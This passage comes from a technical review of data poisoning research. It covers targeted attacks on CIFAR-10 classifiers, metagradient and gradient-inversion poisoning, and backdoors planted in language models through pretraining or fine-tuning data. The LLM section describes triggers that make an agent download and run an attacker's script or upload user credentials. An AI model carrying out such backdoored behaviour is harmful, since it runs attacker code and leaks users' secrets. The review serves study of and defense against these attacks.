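If every attack had the same 78.94% chance of succeeding in each run, about 15% of attacks (0.7894⁸) would succeed in all eight runs, and about 1.3% would succeed in three or fewer. The actual shares are about 4 and 13 times as large, so some combinations of image and class are much easier to attack than others. The seed still mattered for the remaining 24% of attacks, which succeeded in four to seven of the eight runs.

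Eight runs give only a rough estimate of any one attack's success rate. An attack with a 92% chance of success would succeed eight times in a row about half the time, so many of the attacks that never failed in these runs may still fail sometimes. Some of the differences between attacks could also come from luck in making the poison. Tests of *MetaPoison* found that this kind of luck had little effect, but Xu and colleagues do not report a similar test for gradient matching.

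### Predicting success from clean training

Xu and colleagues then asked whether clean training can show in advance which targets are easy. Their main measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of correct predictions on an image throughout training. They train M clean networks from different initial weights for N epochs each and record the prediction on the image x_t, with true label y_t, after every epoch:

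EPA = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1[fₘ,ₙ(x_t) = y_t].

Here fₘ,ₙ is network m after epoch n, and the bracket is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 100 networks and 40 epochs, which gives 4,000 predictions per image. The predicted label of an image with a low EPA often changes during clean training, so a small effect from the poison should be more likely to change its final label.

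For each class, they tested this on the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest, which took 72,000 training runs with poisoned data. For aeroplanes, gradient matching succeeded in 47.28% of runs on the high-EPA images and 93.83% on the low-EPA ones. The next table adds smaller tests from the same paper. TinyImageNet has only 500 training images per class.

| Test of gradient matching | High EPA | Middle EPA | Low EPA |
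|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes, 1% poison | 47.3% | not tested | 93.8% |
| Dogs, 1% poison | 96.3% | not tested | 98.8% |
| Dogs, 0.1% poison | 26.3% | not tested | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10 images to "bird", VGG-13 network | 21.9% | 78.1% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet, first poison class | 65.6% | 84.4% | 25.0% |
| TinyImageNet, second poison class | 78.1% | 93.8% | 53.1% |

The two rows for dogs show that EPA is uninformative when the attack is almost certain to succeed or to fail. On TinyImageNet, the low-EPA images were the hardest to poison, the opposite of what was expected. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had too few images per class to learn well, which would make the networks' predictions during training noisy.

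Comparing the two extremes makes EPA look more accurate than it is for a typical image. On 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, so a linear fit on EPA would explain about 2% of the variation. For Bullseye polytope, a later attack related to feature collision, the correlation was −0.511, so a linear fit would explain about 26%.

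Some low-EPA targets may also need no poison, because clean networks often misclassify these images and sometimes already predict the class the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and class from a later analysis for this reason. They do not mention removing them from the comparison of high and low EPA, so part of the success on low-EPA images may be ordinary error.

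EPA can help identify images that are easy to poison even though the finished network classifies them with high confidence. In a test that tried to make a network classify aeroplanes as birds, Xu and colleagues picked a group of images with lower EPA on which the final network was still more than 98% confident in the correct label. The attack succeeded in 90.5% of runs on these images and 46.8% on the high-EPA group, although final confidence was above 99% in both.

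A user who does not know the true label can replace EPA with the share of predictions that go to the most commonly predicted label. Among the 40% of test images with the highest scores on this measure, that label was correct 98% of the time. The measure correlated less strongly with attack success than EPA did, at −0.095 for gradient matching and −0.390 for Bullseye polytope.

### Distance to a poisoned model

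EPA gives each image one score, but the same aeroplane may be easy to turn into a bird and hard to turn into a frog. Xu and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the poisoning distance δ, for each combination of image and poison class. It starts from clean weights w_c and takes a single gradient step on the target with the attacker's label y_p. The distance is the smallest step size that changes the prediction:

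δ = min{η > 0 : f(x_t; w_c − ηg) = y_p}, where g is the gradient of the loss on (x_t, y_p) at w_c.

To find δ, they double the step size until the prediction changes and then repeatedly halve the interval that contains the change. Calculating δ for all nine classes takes 1.3 seconds per image. The calculation requires only a clean network, not training data or poison. Because δ is a step size, the weights move a distance of δ times the length of g.

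The third measure is τ, a budget bound from the work on gradient canceling. It gives the least poison that can make the gradient zero at chosen target parameters. Xu and colleagues use the weights after the step of size δ as the target. They print the denominator of the formula as W(c − 1/e), while the original has W((c − 1)/e) for c classes. If they also used the printed version in their calculations, their values for ten classes are too low by a factor of about 1.6, but the ranking of targets is the same.

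For each of the ten true classes, Xu and colleagues compared the poison classes that were easiest and hardest to reach. Both measures were lower for the easier class in eight of the ten cases. For birds, the average δ was 0.097 for the easiest class, where 84% of attacks succeeded, and 0.114 for the hardest, where 60% did. For horses, both measures were higher for the easier class. Random guessing would get at least eight out of ten right about 5% of the time, so this comparison alone is suggestive but not conclusive.

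The average difference in δ also followed the difference in success rate across 36,000 pairs of poison classes, where both classes in a pair were for the same image. Among images with similar EPA, the two measures separated easy from hard targets better than EPA did. These results are averages over many attacks, so a single prediction can still be far off.

The values of τ are not the amount of poison needed to misclassify the target. In the comparison of easiest and hardest classes, the averages range from 0.04% to 0.34%, or about 20 to 170 images, yet many attacks failed even though the attacker used 500. The bound also applies only to the particular weights that one gradient step produced.

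### Hard targets and weak attacks

Repeated retraining lets us measure the difficulty of a targeted attack as a probability. For a given target image, attacker's label and set of poison D_p, let P(D_p) be the probability, over random seeds, that the trained network gives the target that label. The best possible attack would choose D_p to make P as large as the budget allows. Xu and colleagues estimate P for the poison that gradient matching finds. This P cannot exceed that of the best attack but may be well below it, so a low success rate need not mean that the target is hard to poison.

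Xu and colleagues tested gradient matching on ten high-EPA images with different amounts of poison. It succeeded in 63.8% of runs with 1% poison, 77.5% with 2% and 72.5% with 5%. They conclude that difficulty depends largely on the target. But success would also level off if gradient matching made poor use of the extra poisoned images. EPA and δ also lack a theorem like the upper limit on damage that Suya and colleagues proved for linear classifiers.

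With frozen features, feature collision succeeded 1.2% of the time on high-EPA images, while Bullseye polytope succeeded 49.8% of the time on the same images. Testing only feature collision would have made these images seem almost impossible to poison.

Xu and colleagues recommend that evaluators report success on the images with the highest EPA, arguing that an average over random targets hides an attack's weaknesses. This measure suits someone comparing attacks, or an attacker who needs to get one particular image past a classifier. An attacker who can choose the target would pick an easy one, as Shafahi and colleagues did when they targeted the aeroplane images classified with the least certainty. For a defender facing that attacker, the low-EPA images matter most. Xu and colleagues suggest checking those by hand or comparing the predictions of several networks.

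## Attacks that follow the whole training run

Gradient matching compares gradients at one set of weights, and *MetaPoison* simulates two training steps at a time. Neither calculates how the poison would change the result of a complete training run. Indiscriminate attacks on neural networks have mostly avoided this calculation too, or used a formula that assumes training has reached a well-behaved minimum. Their success may have been limited because networks resist poisoning, or only because attackers used the wrong derivative. Newer methods can differentiate through the whole run, so researchers can test the second explanation.

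### The derivative at a minimum

To calculate the hypergradient, the attacker has to find how the trained weights ŵ depend on a poisoned example x. If training ends at a minimum of the loss L, the gradient there is zero. When x changes slightly, ŵ has to move so that the gradient stays zero:

∇ₓ∇_w L + (∂ŵ/∂x)ᵀ H = 0.

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the weights. Solving for ∂ŵ/∂x and applying the chain rule to the attacker's objective A gives the formula that TGDA uses:

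∇ₓA = −(∇ₓ∇_w L) H⁻¹ ∇_w A.

The formula requires a zero gradient and an invertible Hessian. A strongly convex loss always has an invertible Hessian, and training can bring its gradient as close to zero as needed. Neural networks often meet neither condition.

In the one-weight example with two minima, the Hessian is 3w² − 1, so the formula gives dw/dε = −u/(3w² − 1). With u = 10, the derivative at the right minimum is −5 on clean data and −7.6 at 2% poison. At 3.85% poison, where the right minimum disappears, the Hessian is zero and the derivative does not exist.

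### Influence functions in deep networks

Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, apply the same formula to the removal of a training example. If there are n examples, removing z changes the loss ℓ on a test example z′ by approximately

(1/n) ∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Researchers can check this estimate by retraining without z. Basu, Pope and Feizi did this in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) for small networks trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, where they could compute the Hessian exactly. They compared the estimated and actual effects using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of values have the same ranking.

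For a network with one hidden layer of five neurons, the correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without weight decay, it was 0.508. The Hessian was also singular in that case, so inverting it required damping, which means adding a small multiple of the identity matrix. In another test, widening a network from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Deeper networks also gave worse estimates.

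Basu and colleagues started each retraining run from the weights they had already trained, so a change of seed cannot explain these failures. They attribute the failures to the linear approximation, which becomes less accurate as the loss curves more sharply. The exact correlations are uncertain, since each one used a single test flower and at most 25 of the 150 flowers in the dataset. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) and considered the cause still unclear.

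Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the discrepancy into five parts:

- The formula describes retraining from the current weights, while real retraining starts from new random ones.
- Damping keeps the estimated new weights close to the old ones.
- Training usually stops before the gradient is zero, so some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer.
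- The formula is a linear approximation.
- For a large network, software can only approximate the product with H⁻¹.

The first three accounted for most of the discrepancy. For most networks, the last two were at least ten times smaller, which conflicts with Basu and colleagues' explanation. Bae and colleagues found that influence functions instead accurately estimate the effect of removing an example while keeping the network's predictions close to its current ones. That estimate is useful for finding mislabelled examples, but much less useful for poisoning a victim that trains from new random weights. It may suit an attacker who poisons fine-tuning data and knows the starting weights.

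Influence functions have since become practical for language models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models, one with and one without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact, so they knew which sentences had taught it. The sentences with the highest influence scores were relevant on average, but did not always contain the pattern or fact.

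### Differentiating through the training steps

The other way to compute the hypergradient does not assume that training reaches a minimum. It treats training as a sequence of T steps, w_{t+1} = w_t − h∇_w L(x, w_t), and applies the chain rule to each step in reverse order:

1. Calculate v = ∇_w A at the final weights, and set the running total for ∇ₓA to zero.
2. Go back one step to w_t. Subtract h(∇ₓ∇_w L)v from the total, where the derivatives are taken at w_t.
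3. Replace v with v − hHv, and return to step 2 until the start of training.

At each stage, v is the rate at which the attacker's objective would change if the weights at that point were slightly different.

This procedure needs the weights from every training step, and storing them all takes too much memory for a large network. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) recovers them by running gradient descent backwards from the final weights. It calculates w_{t−1} as w_t + h∇_w L(w_t), which is an approximation because the original step used the gradient at w_{t−1}.

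The attack was tested on a spam filter with ten hidden neurons and 100 training emails. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the filter's error rose to as much as 25%, compared with 30% for linear classifiers. The attack computed derivatives through only 200 training steps for the network and fewer for the linear models. Researchers still use hypergradients of this kind on simpler models, as in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026).

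*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* avoids the backward approximation with an algorithm called REPLAY. A metagradient is the derivative of a trained model's performance with respect to any choice made before training. When that choice is the poison, the metagradient is the hypergradient. REPLAY fixes all random choices, so it can recreate any earlier weights by repeating part of the run. It divides training into k segments and saves the weights at the start of each. It then works backwards, rerunning each segment and dividing it again until the pieces are short enough to hold in memory. With 10,000 steps and k = 10, this takes about 40 saved states and five times the training steps of a single run.

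The result is exact for that run, and it can differ greatly from the formula for a minimum. In the example with two minima, a run on clean data that starts at 0.1 reaches a weight of 0.90 after 3 units of time under gradient flow. The derivative of this weight with respect to ε, again with u = 10, is about −23, compared with −5 at the minimum. It is so large because the run started near the top of the hill, where small changes grow. By time 6 it has shrunk to about −5.1, even though 1% poison would send this run to the other minimum. So we can't always tell from an exact derivative that a slightly larger change would have a very different effect.

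### Making training smooth enough

Metagradients of standard training procedures turned out to be of little use for optimisation, and were often infinite. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* attributes this to a lack of smoothness, meaning that the derivative changes abruptly when the data change slightly. Let f(z) be the loss of a model trained on data z, let v be a direction in which to change the data, and let c be a small number. The paper defines metasmoothness by

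S = |Δ(z + cv) − Δ(z)| / c, where Δ(z) = [f(z + cv) − f(z)] / c.

A small S means that two successive small changes to the data have nearly the same effect. In the example with two minima, S is small when the run stays in one basin and very large when it switches to the other.

For networks, the researchers used a simpler measure of smoothness. They trained a network on the original data, again after one small change, and again after two, then checked whether the second change moved each weight in the same direction as the first. Wider networks scored better, as did networks that normalised values before each nonlinear function and scaled down the outputs of the last layer. The smoothest networks were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones.

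### Poisoning CIFAR-10 with metagradients

The researchers let the metagradient attack poison 1,000 of the 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the same number as gradient canceling. In each round, the attacker trained a ResNet-9 on the poisoned data and calculated the metagradient of the network's loss on a batch of separate images. The attacker then changed every poisoned pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raised the loss, keeping pixel values within the valid range.

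The metagradient attack lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on clean data. Gradient canceling, the earlier attack, had barely lowered accuracy, but this did not prove that the network resisted poisoning. However, the two attacks may not have been allowed the same changes, because the metagradient attack also optimised the labels, whereas gradient canceling in its original form leaves them unchanged.

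The attack seems to work on unseen seeds. In every round, the researchers trained a new model from random initial weights on reshuffled data, measured its test accuracy, and only then used it to update the poison. Each accuracy figure therefore comes from a model that had not influenced the poison it was trained on. But the poison also changed between rounds, and the paper does not report how much accuracy varies when many victim models train on the same final poison.

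A harder test used a standard version of the network, without the changes made for smoothness. The same poison lowered its accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%. An attacker who does not control the victim's training procedure can therefore still cause most of the accuracy loss, at least when the architecture is similar.

An attacker who uses a new seed in each round follows the gradient of the average loss over seeds, estimated from one run at a time. This estimate can be poor if poison moves runs between basins. In the example with two minima, 1% poison lowers the average final weight from 0 to about −0.13. Only about −0.05 of this comes from the movement of the minima, and the rest comes from the 4% of runs that switch sides. If training stops after a finite time, the effect of switching appears in the metagradient, but mainly in the few runs that start very close to the top of the hill. An attacker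 who samples a small number of seeds would probably miss these runs.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate errors in the derivative from variation between seeds. Let f be the loss of a model retrained on different data, which varies with the seed, and let f̂ be a prediction of it. Then

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f).

A better derivative can reduce only the first term. Ilyas and Engstrom made the second term zero by fixing the seed, then removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Metagradient predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the losses after retraining, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. Those methods were therefore inaccurate even with a known seed. Removing random images is a milder change than adding optimised poison, so predictions of a strong attack may be less accurate. Compute is less of an obstacle than it was, since *Data Attribution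 via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that calculating a metagradient takes about as much compute as training.

### New poison at every step

An attacker who can watch the training run does not need to predict it. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) studies an attacker who sees the victim's weights at every step and adds new images to each batch. The attacker does not see the clean images in the batch, but has a separate set from the same distribution. The poisoned images must have valid pixel values.

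The method combines two older kinds of attack. In a gradient attack, a participant in shared training sends a harmful gradient instead of the correct one. In gradient inversion, originally a way to violate privacy, the attacker reconstructs someone's training images from their gradient. Bouaziz and colleagues first choose a harmful gradient and then search for images that produce something close to it. Such images may not exist, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values, while their network has 1.6 million weights.

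They tried to imitate three gradient attacks. One reverses the direction of training, and another makes the combined gradient perpendicular to the honest one. The third, called Little is Enough, sends the average honest gradient g shifted by a multiple z of its standard deviation σ in each coordinate. To imitate it, the attacker looks for images whose average gradient g_p minimises

‖g_p − (g − zσ)‖².

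When poison made up 1% of each batch, the first two attacks slightly slowed the training of a small convolutional network. Little is Enough made training diverge in three of four runs, each with different initial weights, and left those networks no better than random guessing. These runs used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and simple averaging of gradients. With Adam, which rescales each update, training took much longer but did not diverge, even when poison made up 20% of each batch. Vision transformers, a different kind of image network, were also vulnerable under Adam, but only to higher shares of poison.

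The 1% figure is not directly comparable with the 3% in most other experiments, because the attacker makes new images at every step. A full run of 50 epochs would therefore contain about half as many different poisoned images as clean ones. Bouaziz and colleagues also found that stopping training early limited the damage.

### Why watching the run makes no difference in the convex case

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that seeing the training run gives the attacker no fundamental advantage when training is convex. A "Byzantine" participant is one who may send anything. The setting is federated learning, in which many users train a shared model ρ without pooling their data. Each user n also has a local model θ_n, and training minimises the sum of the users' losses plus a penalty for each user, such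 as λ‖ρ − θ_n‖².

A gradient attacker can send a different gradient in every round, while a data poisoner chooses a dataset once and then follows the training protocol. The theorem assumes convex losses and a constant learning rate. It also assumes that a user who supplies enough honest data gets a local model close to the one that generated those data, whatever other users supply. Under these conditions, a gradient attack that converges can bring the shared model to a target ρ\* if and only if some fixed dataset can bring it as close to ρ\* as the attacker wants.

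To turn a gradient attack into data poisoning, let g be the gradient that the attacker's messages converge to. The attacker first looks for a local model θ whose penalty exerts the same pull on the shared model. The penalty's gradient at ρ\* is 2λ(ρ\* − θ), which equals g when

θ = ρ\* − g/(2λ).

The attacker then labels many examples according to θ. By the third assumption, training on them produces a local model close to θ, so the shared model ends up close to ρ\*. With convex losses, where training ends depends only on the final pull, not on the messages sent along the way.

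The theorem does not limit how much data the attacker needs. For linear regression, one extreme example is enough. In a test with a linear classifier on MNIST digits, Farhadkhani and colleagues used 2,000 poisoned examples against 60,000 honest ones (about 3.3%) to steer the shared model towards one that labels each digit as the next digit.

The third assumption generally fails for neural networks, because the data cannot determine the order of the neurons. The theorem still applies if every layer except the last is frozen and the attacker can produce inputs with the required features. It also does not cover the diverging runs of Bouaziz and colleagues, because it applies only to attacks that converge.

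### What the attacker loses by fixing the poison in advance

The next table compares the attacks on CIFAR-10. The "Poison" column gives the poisoned share of the training set or of each batch. The accuracies for Adam are the best on validation data.

| Attack | Victim | Poison | Access to the run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient canceling | ResNet-9 | 2.5%, fixed | None | Falls by less than 1 point |
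| Metagradients | Smooth ResNet-9 | 2.5%, fixed | None | 92.4% to 78% |
| Metagradients | Standard ResNet-9 | 2.5%, fixed | None | 92.8% to 82.6% |
| Inverted gradients | Small network, SGD | 1%, new at each step | Current weights | Chance level in 3 of 4 runs |
| Inverted gradients | Small network, Adam | 1%, new at each step | Current weights | 67.1% to 66.3% |
| Harmful gradients sent directly | Small network, Adam | 1%, new at each step | Current weights | 67.1% to about 10% |

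The gap between 78% and chance level suggests that an attacker does much worse when the poison must be fixed before an unknown run. The comparison is rough because the networks and training procedures differ, and the attacker who watches the run uses many more images. A more direct test would be to save the images from a diverged run and use them on a victim with another seed. Bouaziz and colleagues leave to future work the case where an attacker can make new poison only a limited number of times.

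In the last two rows, both attackers know the current weights, but only the one who sends gradients directly succeeds. The other has the separate difficulty of finding images that produce a harmful gradient, and knowing the seed would not help with that.

Seeing the weights helps an attacker only if the best poison depends on them. In the example with two minima, u = 10 pushes hardest to the left at every weight, so an attacker who watches the run does no better than one who fixes the poison in advance. In a network, the gradient that an image produces changes during training, so an image that does harm at one step may do none later.

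Even a very restricted attacker can exploit this access. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an attacker who can change only the labels of some existing examples in each round. For logistic regression, they derive a rule that picks the best labels to flip at each step, though not necessarily over the whole run. Changing 5% of the labels was enough to reduce accuracy substantially or make training unstable.

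### How realistic this access is

In federated learning, the server normally sends the current weights to participants, so an attacker who joins can see them. But participants usually compute their own gradients, so the attacker could send a harmful gradient directly, without poisoning any data. Data poisoning is more useful when the server collects data rather than gradients, or checks that each gradient comes from real examples.

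When a company trains a model privately on data from the web, outsiders cannot see its current weights or add images to each batch. The metagradient attack fits this case better, although it assumes that the attacker knows the training procedure and the clean data. Outsiders have more access to services that keep learning from their users. Muñoz-González and colleagues give the example of PDFRate, an online malware detector that lets users correct its decisions. A malicious user could submit false corrections over time and watch how the decisions change, but would not see the weights.

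Bouaziz and colleagues argue that attackers may control well over 1% of the data, since estimates of the share of bots among Twitter users range from 5% to 15%. This supports their assumption about the amount of poison, but not their assumption about access to the weights. Like El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, they suggest that an attacker without this access could train a substitute model and make poison for that. But the substitute would soon differ from the victim, because training amplifies even the smallest difference in initial weights.

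## Backdoors in large language models

An attacker who posts text on the web doesn't know the initial weights, the order of the data or even the size of the model that a company will later train on it. Backdoors in large language models have still been fairly predictable in some experiments, even though each poisoned document only paired a trigger with a response and wasn't optimised against any particular network.

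### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from random initial weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice this amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and repeated every combination with three seeds, for a total of 72 models.

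Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a short trigger string, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were intended to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues tested this by having each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the continuations. They considered an attack successful if the trigger increased perplexity by 50.

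The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the poisoning ratio fell by a factor of more than 20 without weakening the attack.

Three seeds are few for any one combination of model size and data size, but all 24 runs across the eight combinations with 250 documents succeeded. If these runs share one success rate, it is probably above 88%.

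In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues varied the starting weights by using three saved versions of Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, from early, halfway and late in its training. They trained each version on batches containing only poisoned examples, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. With the same learning rate, all three learned this within about four batches. However, the versions came from one training run, so they may have more in common than models trained from different seeds.

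In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, using between 1,000 and 100,000 examples in total. A formula they fitted to the results implies that reaching 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset and 34 in the largest. They caution that many other formulas would fit.

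### A backdoor that survives clean post-training

Developers normally train a pretrained language model further before releasing it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives this further training. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that writes shell commands. This post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning on shell tasks.

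The attacker wanted the agent to run a command that would download and execute a script from a particular address. One trigger was a rare string of ten Japanese punctuation marks, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Each model received only one of two kinds of poison. The first kind was fake conversations in which an assistant answered the trigger with the command. The second was ordinary-looking documents, such as notes on a software change, which stated that the trigger called for the command.

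Hu and colleagues drew 32 responses to each of about 1,000 test prompts containing the trigger, and counted a prompt as a success if at least one response contained the attacker's command. The success rate is therefore a share of prompts, whereas the rates for image classifiers were shares of training runs. The table shows the results for the ordinary-looking documents after all three stages, with the lowest and highest of three seeds in brackets.

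| Trigger | Parameters | Prompts with a success in 32 responses | Single responses that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
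| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

Clean post-training hardly weakened the backdoor. In the largest model, the file-path trigger had a success rate of 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after the second stage and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rates for the rare string at the same stages were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Fake conversations worked much worse, with final rates of 3.2% for the file path and 0.0% for the rare string.

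Counting a prompt as a success if any of its 32 responses contains the command makes the attack look stronger than sampling one response would, and it hides differences between prompts. If every response to the rare string had a 1.8% chance of containing the command, about 44% of prompts would produce the command at least once. Only 10.5% did, so the backdoor must work repeatedly on some prompts and hardly ever on others.

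The seed also mattered more here than in the experiments with gibberish. On the middle-sized model, the same attack succeeded on 24% of prompts with one seed and 84% with another. On the largest model, success rates across seeds ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% right after pretraining, but from 83.8% to 97.7% after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues attribute the low early rates to the model's unfamiliarity with the chat format. Models trained with different seeds may therefore have learned the association about equally well and differed mainly in whether they could use it in that format.

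With 250 documents, the success rate was zero at every model size, in single runs. These documents contained about 200 tokens each, compared with 1,680 in Souly and colleagues' work, so 2,500 of them contain about as much text as 250 of the longer ones. With 2,500 documents, the success rate was 1.4% on the largest model with the rare string. Learning an exact command and keeping it through post-training probably takes more poison than learning to write gibberish.

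### Why the seed may matter little

One hypothesis is that clean data does little to counteract this kind of attack. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it rarely penalises a model for responding strangely to the trigger. If so, the attack could add the new response to whichever solution a training run reaches, without having to change how the model handles ordinary inputs. In a targeted attack on an image classifier, by contrast, clean images similar to the target push the classifier towards labelling the target correctly.

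The example with two minima can illustrate this if we add a second weight. Let w determine the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs, with the same clean loss (w²−1)²/4 as before. Let v determine its response to the trigger, where 0 is an ordinary response and 1 is the attacker's. Suppose that v starts at 0 and that each poisoned example moves it 1% of the remaining distance to 1. After N poisoned examples,

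v = 1 − 0.99ᴺ,

which is 0.63 for 100 examples and 0.92 for 250. The result does not depend on the number of clean examples, or on whether w ends at −1 or +1.

Suppose that each clean example also shrinks v by a small fraction d. With r clean examples for each poisoned one, v settles near 0.01/(0.01 + rd). Clean data then makes little difference until rd approaches 1%, so the hypothesis is in effect that d is very small.

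Some theoretical work supports the idea that a model can learn a backdoor without changing much else. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) considers a linear classifier and a trigger of strength α, orthogonal to the clean weights, and adds α^(−1/2) times the trigger direction to those weights. As α grows, this addition shrinks towards zero, but the margin by which the classifier gives poisoned examples the attacker's label grows like √α. So when the trigger is strong, a solution very close to the clean one fits the poisoned examples.

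*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) studies a single neuron with a quadratic term. If the attacker poisons a share π of one class, accuracy on clean inputs changes only by order π². With 99% less poison, a linear model needs a trigger ten times as strong, but a neuron whose feature is aligned with the trigger needs one only about 3.2 times as strong. The theorem assumes the direction of this feature is fixed, which makes training convex, so it can't explain why models trained from different seeds would learn the same backdoor.

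Studies of finished models give mixed support. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model that had learned during pretraining to switch from English to French after a Latin phrase. The trigger's signal travelled through a part of the model's internal space that ordinary language processing did not interfere with. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compared the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that respond to triggers with those that process natural language. The two sets shared 18% to 43% of their combined heads, so the separation was incomplete.

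A backdoor can activate without its trigger even if the trigger is rare. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), models trained to respond to short medical phrases that were rare in ordinary text often behaved the same way without the phrase. Models trained on long, structured triggers distinguished much more cleanly between text with and without the trigger, even when parts of the trigger were more common.

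Hu and colleagues' results are also a reason to examine the response, not just the trigger. In their file-path prompts, the user asked the agent to set up a computer, sometimes with a remote script, so the attacker's command was close to what the user wanted. They put the rare string in unrelated tasks, excluding requests to download or install anything. Ordinary training may therefore have opposed the command more strongly when the trigger was the rare string. This would fit the hypothesis, but the two triggers also differed in other ways.

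When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. Training that directly opposed the backdoor's response worked much faster, and fine-tuning on 2,000 German questions with English answers almost eliminated it. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by training models from many random seeds on the same poisoned data and varying how often the trigger appears in clean text with an ordinary continuation.

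### Fine-tuning runs that end differently

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a case where clean data directly opposes the attack. They fine-tuned an agent based on Qwen3-4B to do its normal work but also upload the user's credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. The clean examples were the same kinds of conversation with an earlier date and no upload. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181, with four seeds for each combination near the threshold.

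They considered the backdoor installed if it worked on at least 90% of requests with the trigger. This never happened with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and became common from about 1,000. As Souly and colleagues found, the number of poisoned examples predicted success better than their share of the data. But near the threshold, the number did not determine a run's result. In one combination, the runs from the four seeds ended with training losses within 0.007 of each other, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

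The four runs had similar losses but behaved very differently, as we would expect if training can reach several solutions. They did not necessarily end in separate basins, but a developer could not have told from the training loss which of them had learned the backdoor.

Whether a model learns a complicated trigger may depend on the random seed, even with a lot of data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers made of up to ten strings, all of which had to appear in the input. With nine strings, training runs on some of the five seeds failed to reach the required error rate within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. The consistent results for single-string triggers may therefore not carry over to trigger conditions that are harder to learn.

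The order of the data can also matter. In one test, Souly and colleagues found that 20 poisoned examples left a backdoor if they came at the start of fine-tuning but not if they came at the end. They suspect that the clean examples had changed the weights in a way that made the backdoor harder to learn. If training could reach only one outcome, the order would not affect it.

### Poison that depends on the starting weights

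In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait generates data unrelated to the trait, and a "student" trained on that data sometimes acquires the trait. For example, if a teacher told to love cats writes lists of numbers, a student trained on them may name cats as its favourite animal. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues, who first described the effect, found that the teacher and student must start from the same weights. The same data can therefore pass the trait to one model and have no effect on another with a different initialisation.

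A short calculation shows why shared weights could matter. Suppose that the student has weights w and the teacher has weights w + Δ, where Δ is small. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the student's outputs with respect to its weights. If the student takes one gradient step of size h to reduce half the squared difference between the two models' outputs, its weights change by about hJᵀJΔ. The inner product of this change with Δ is

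h‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0,

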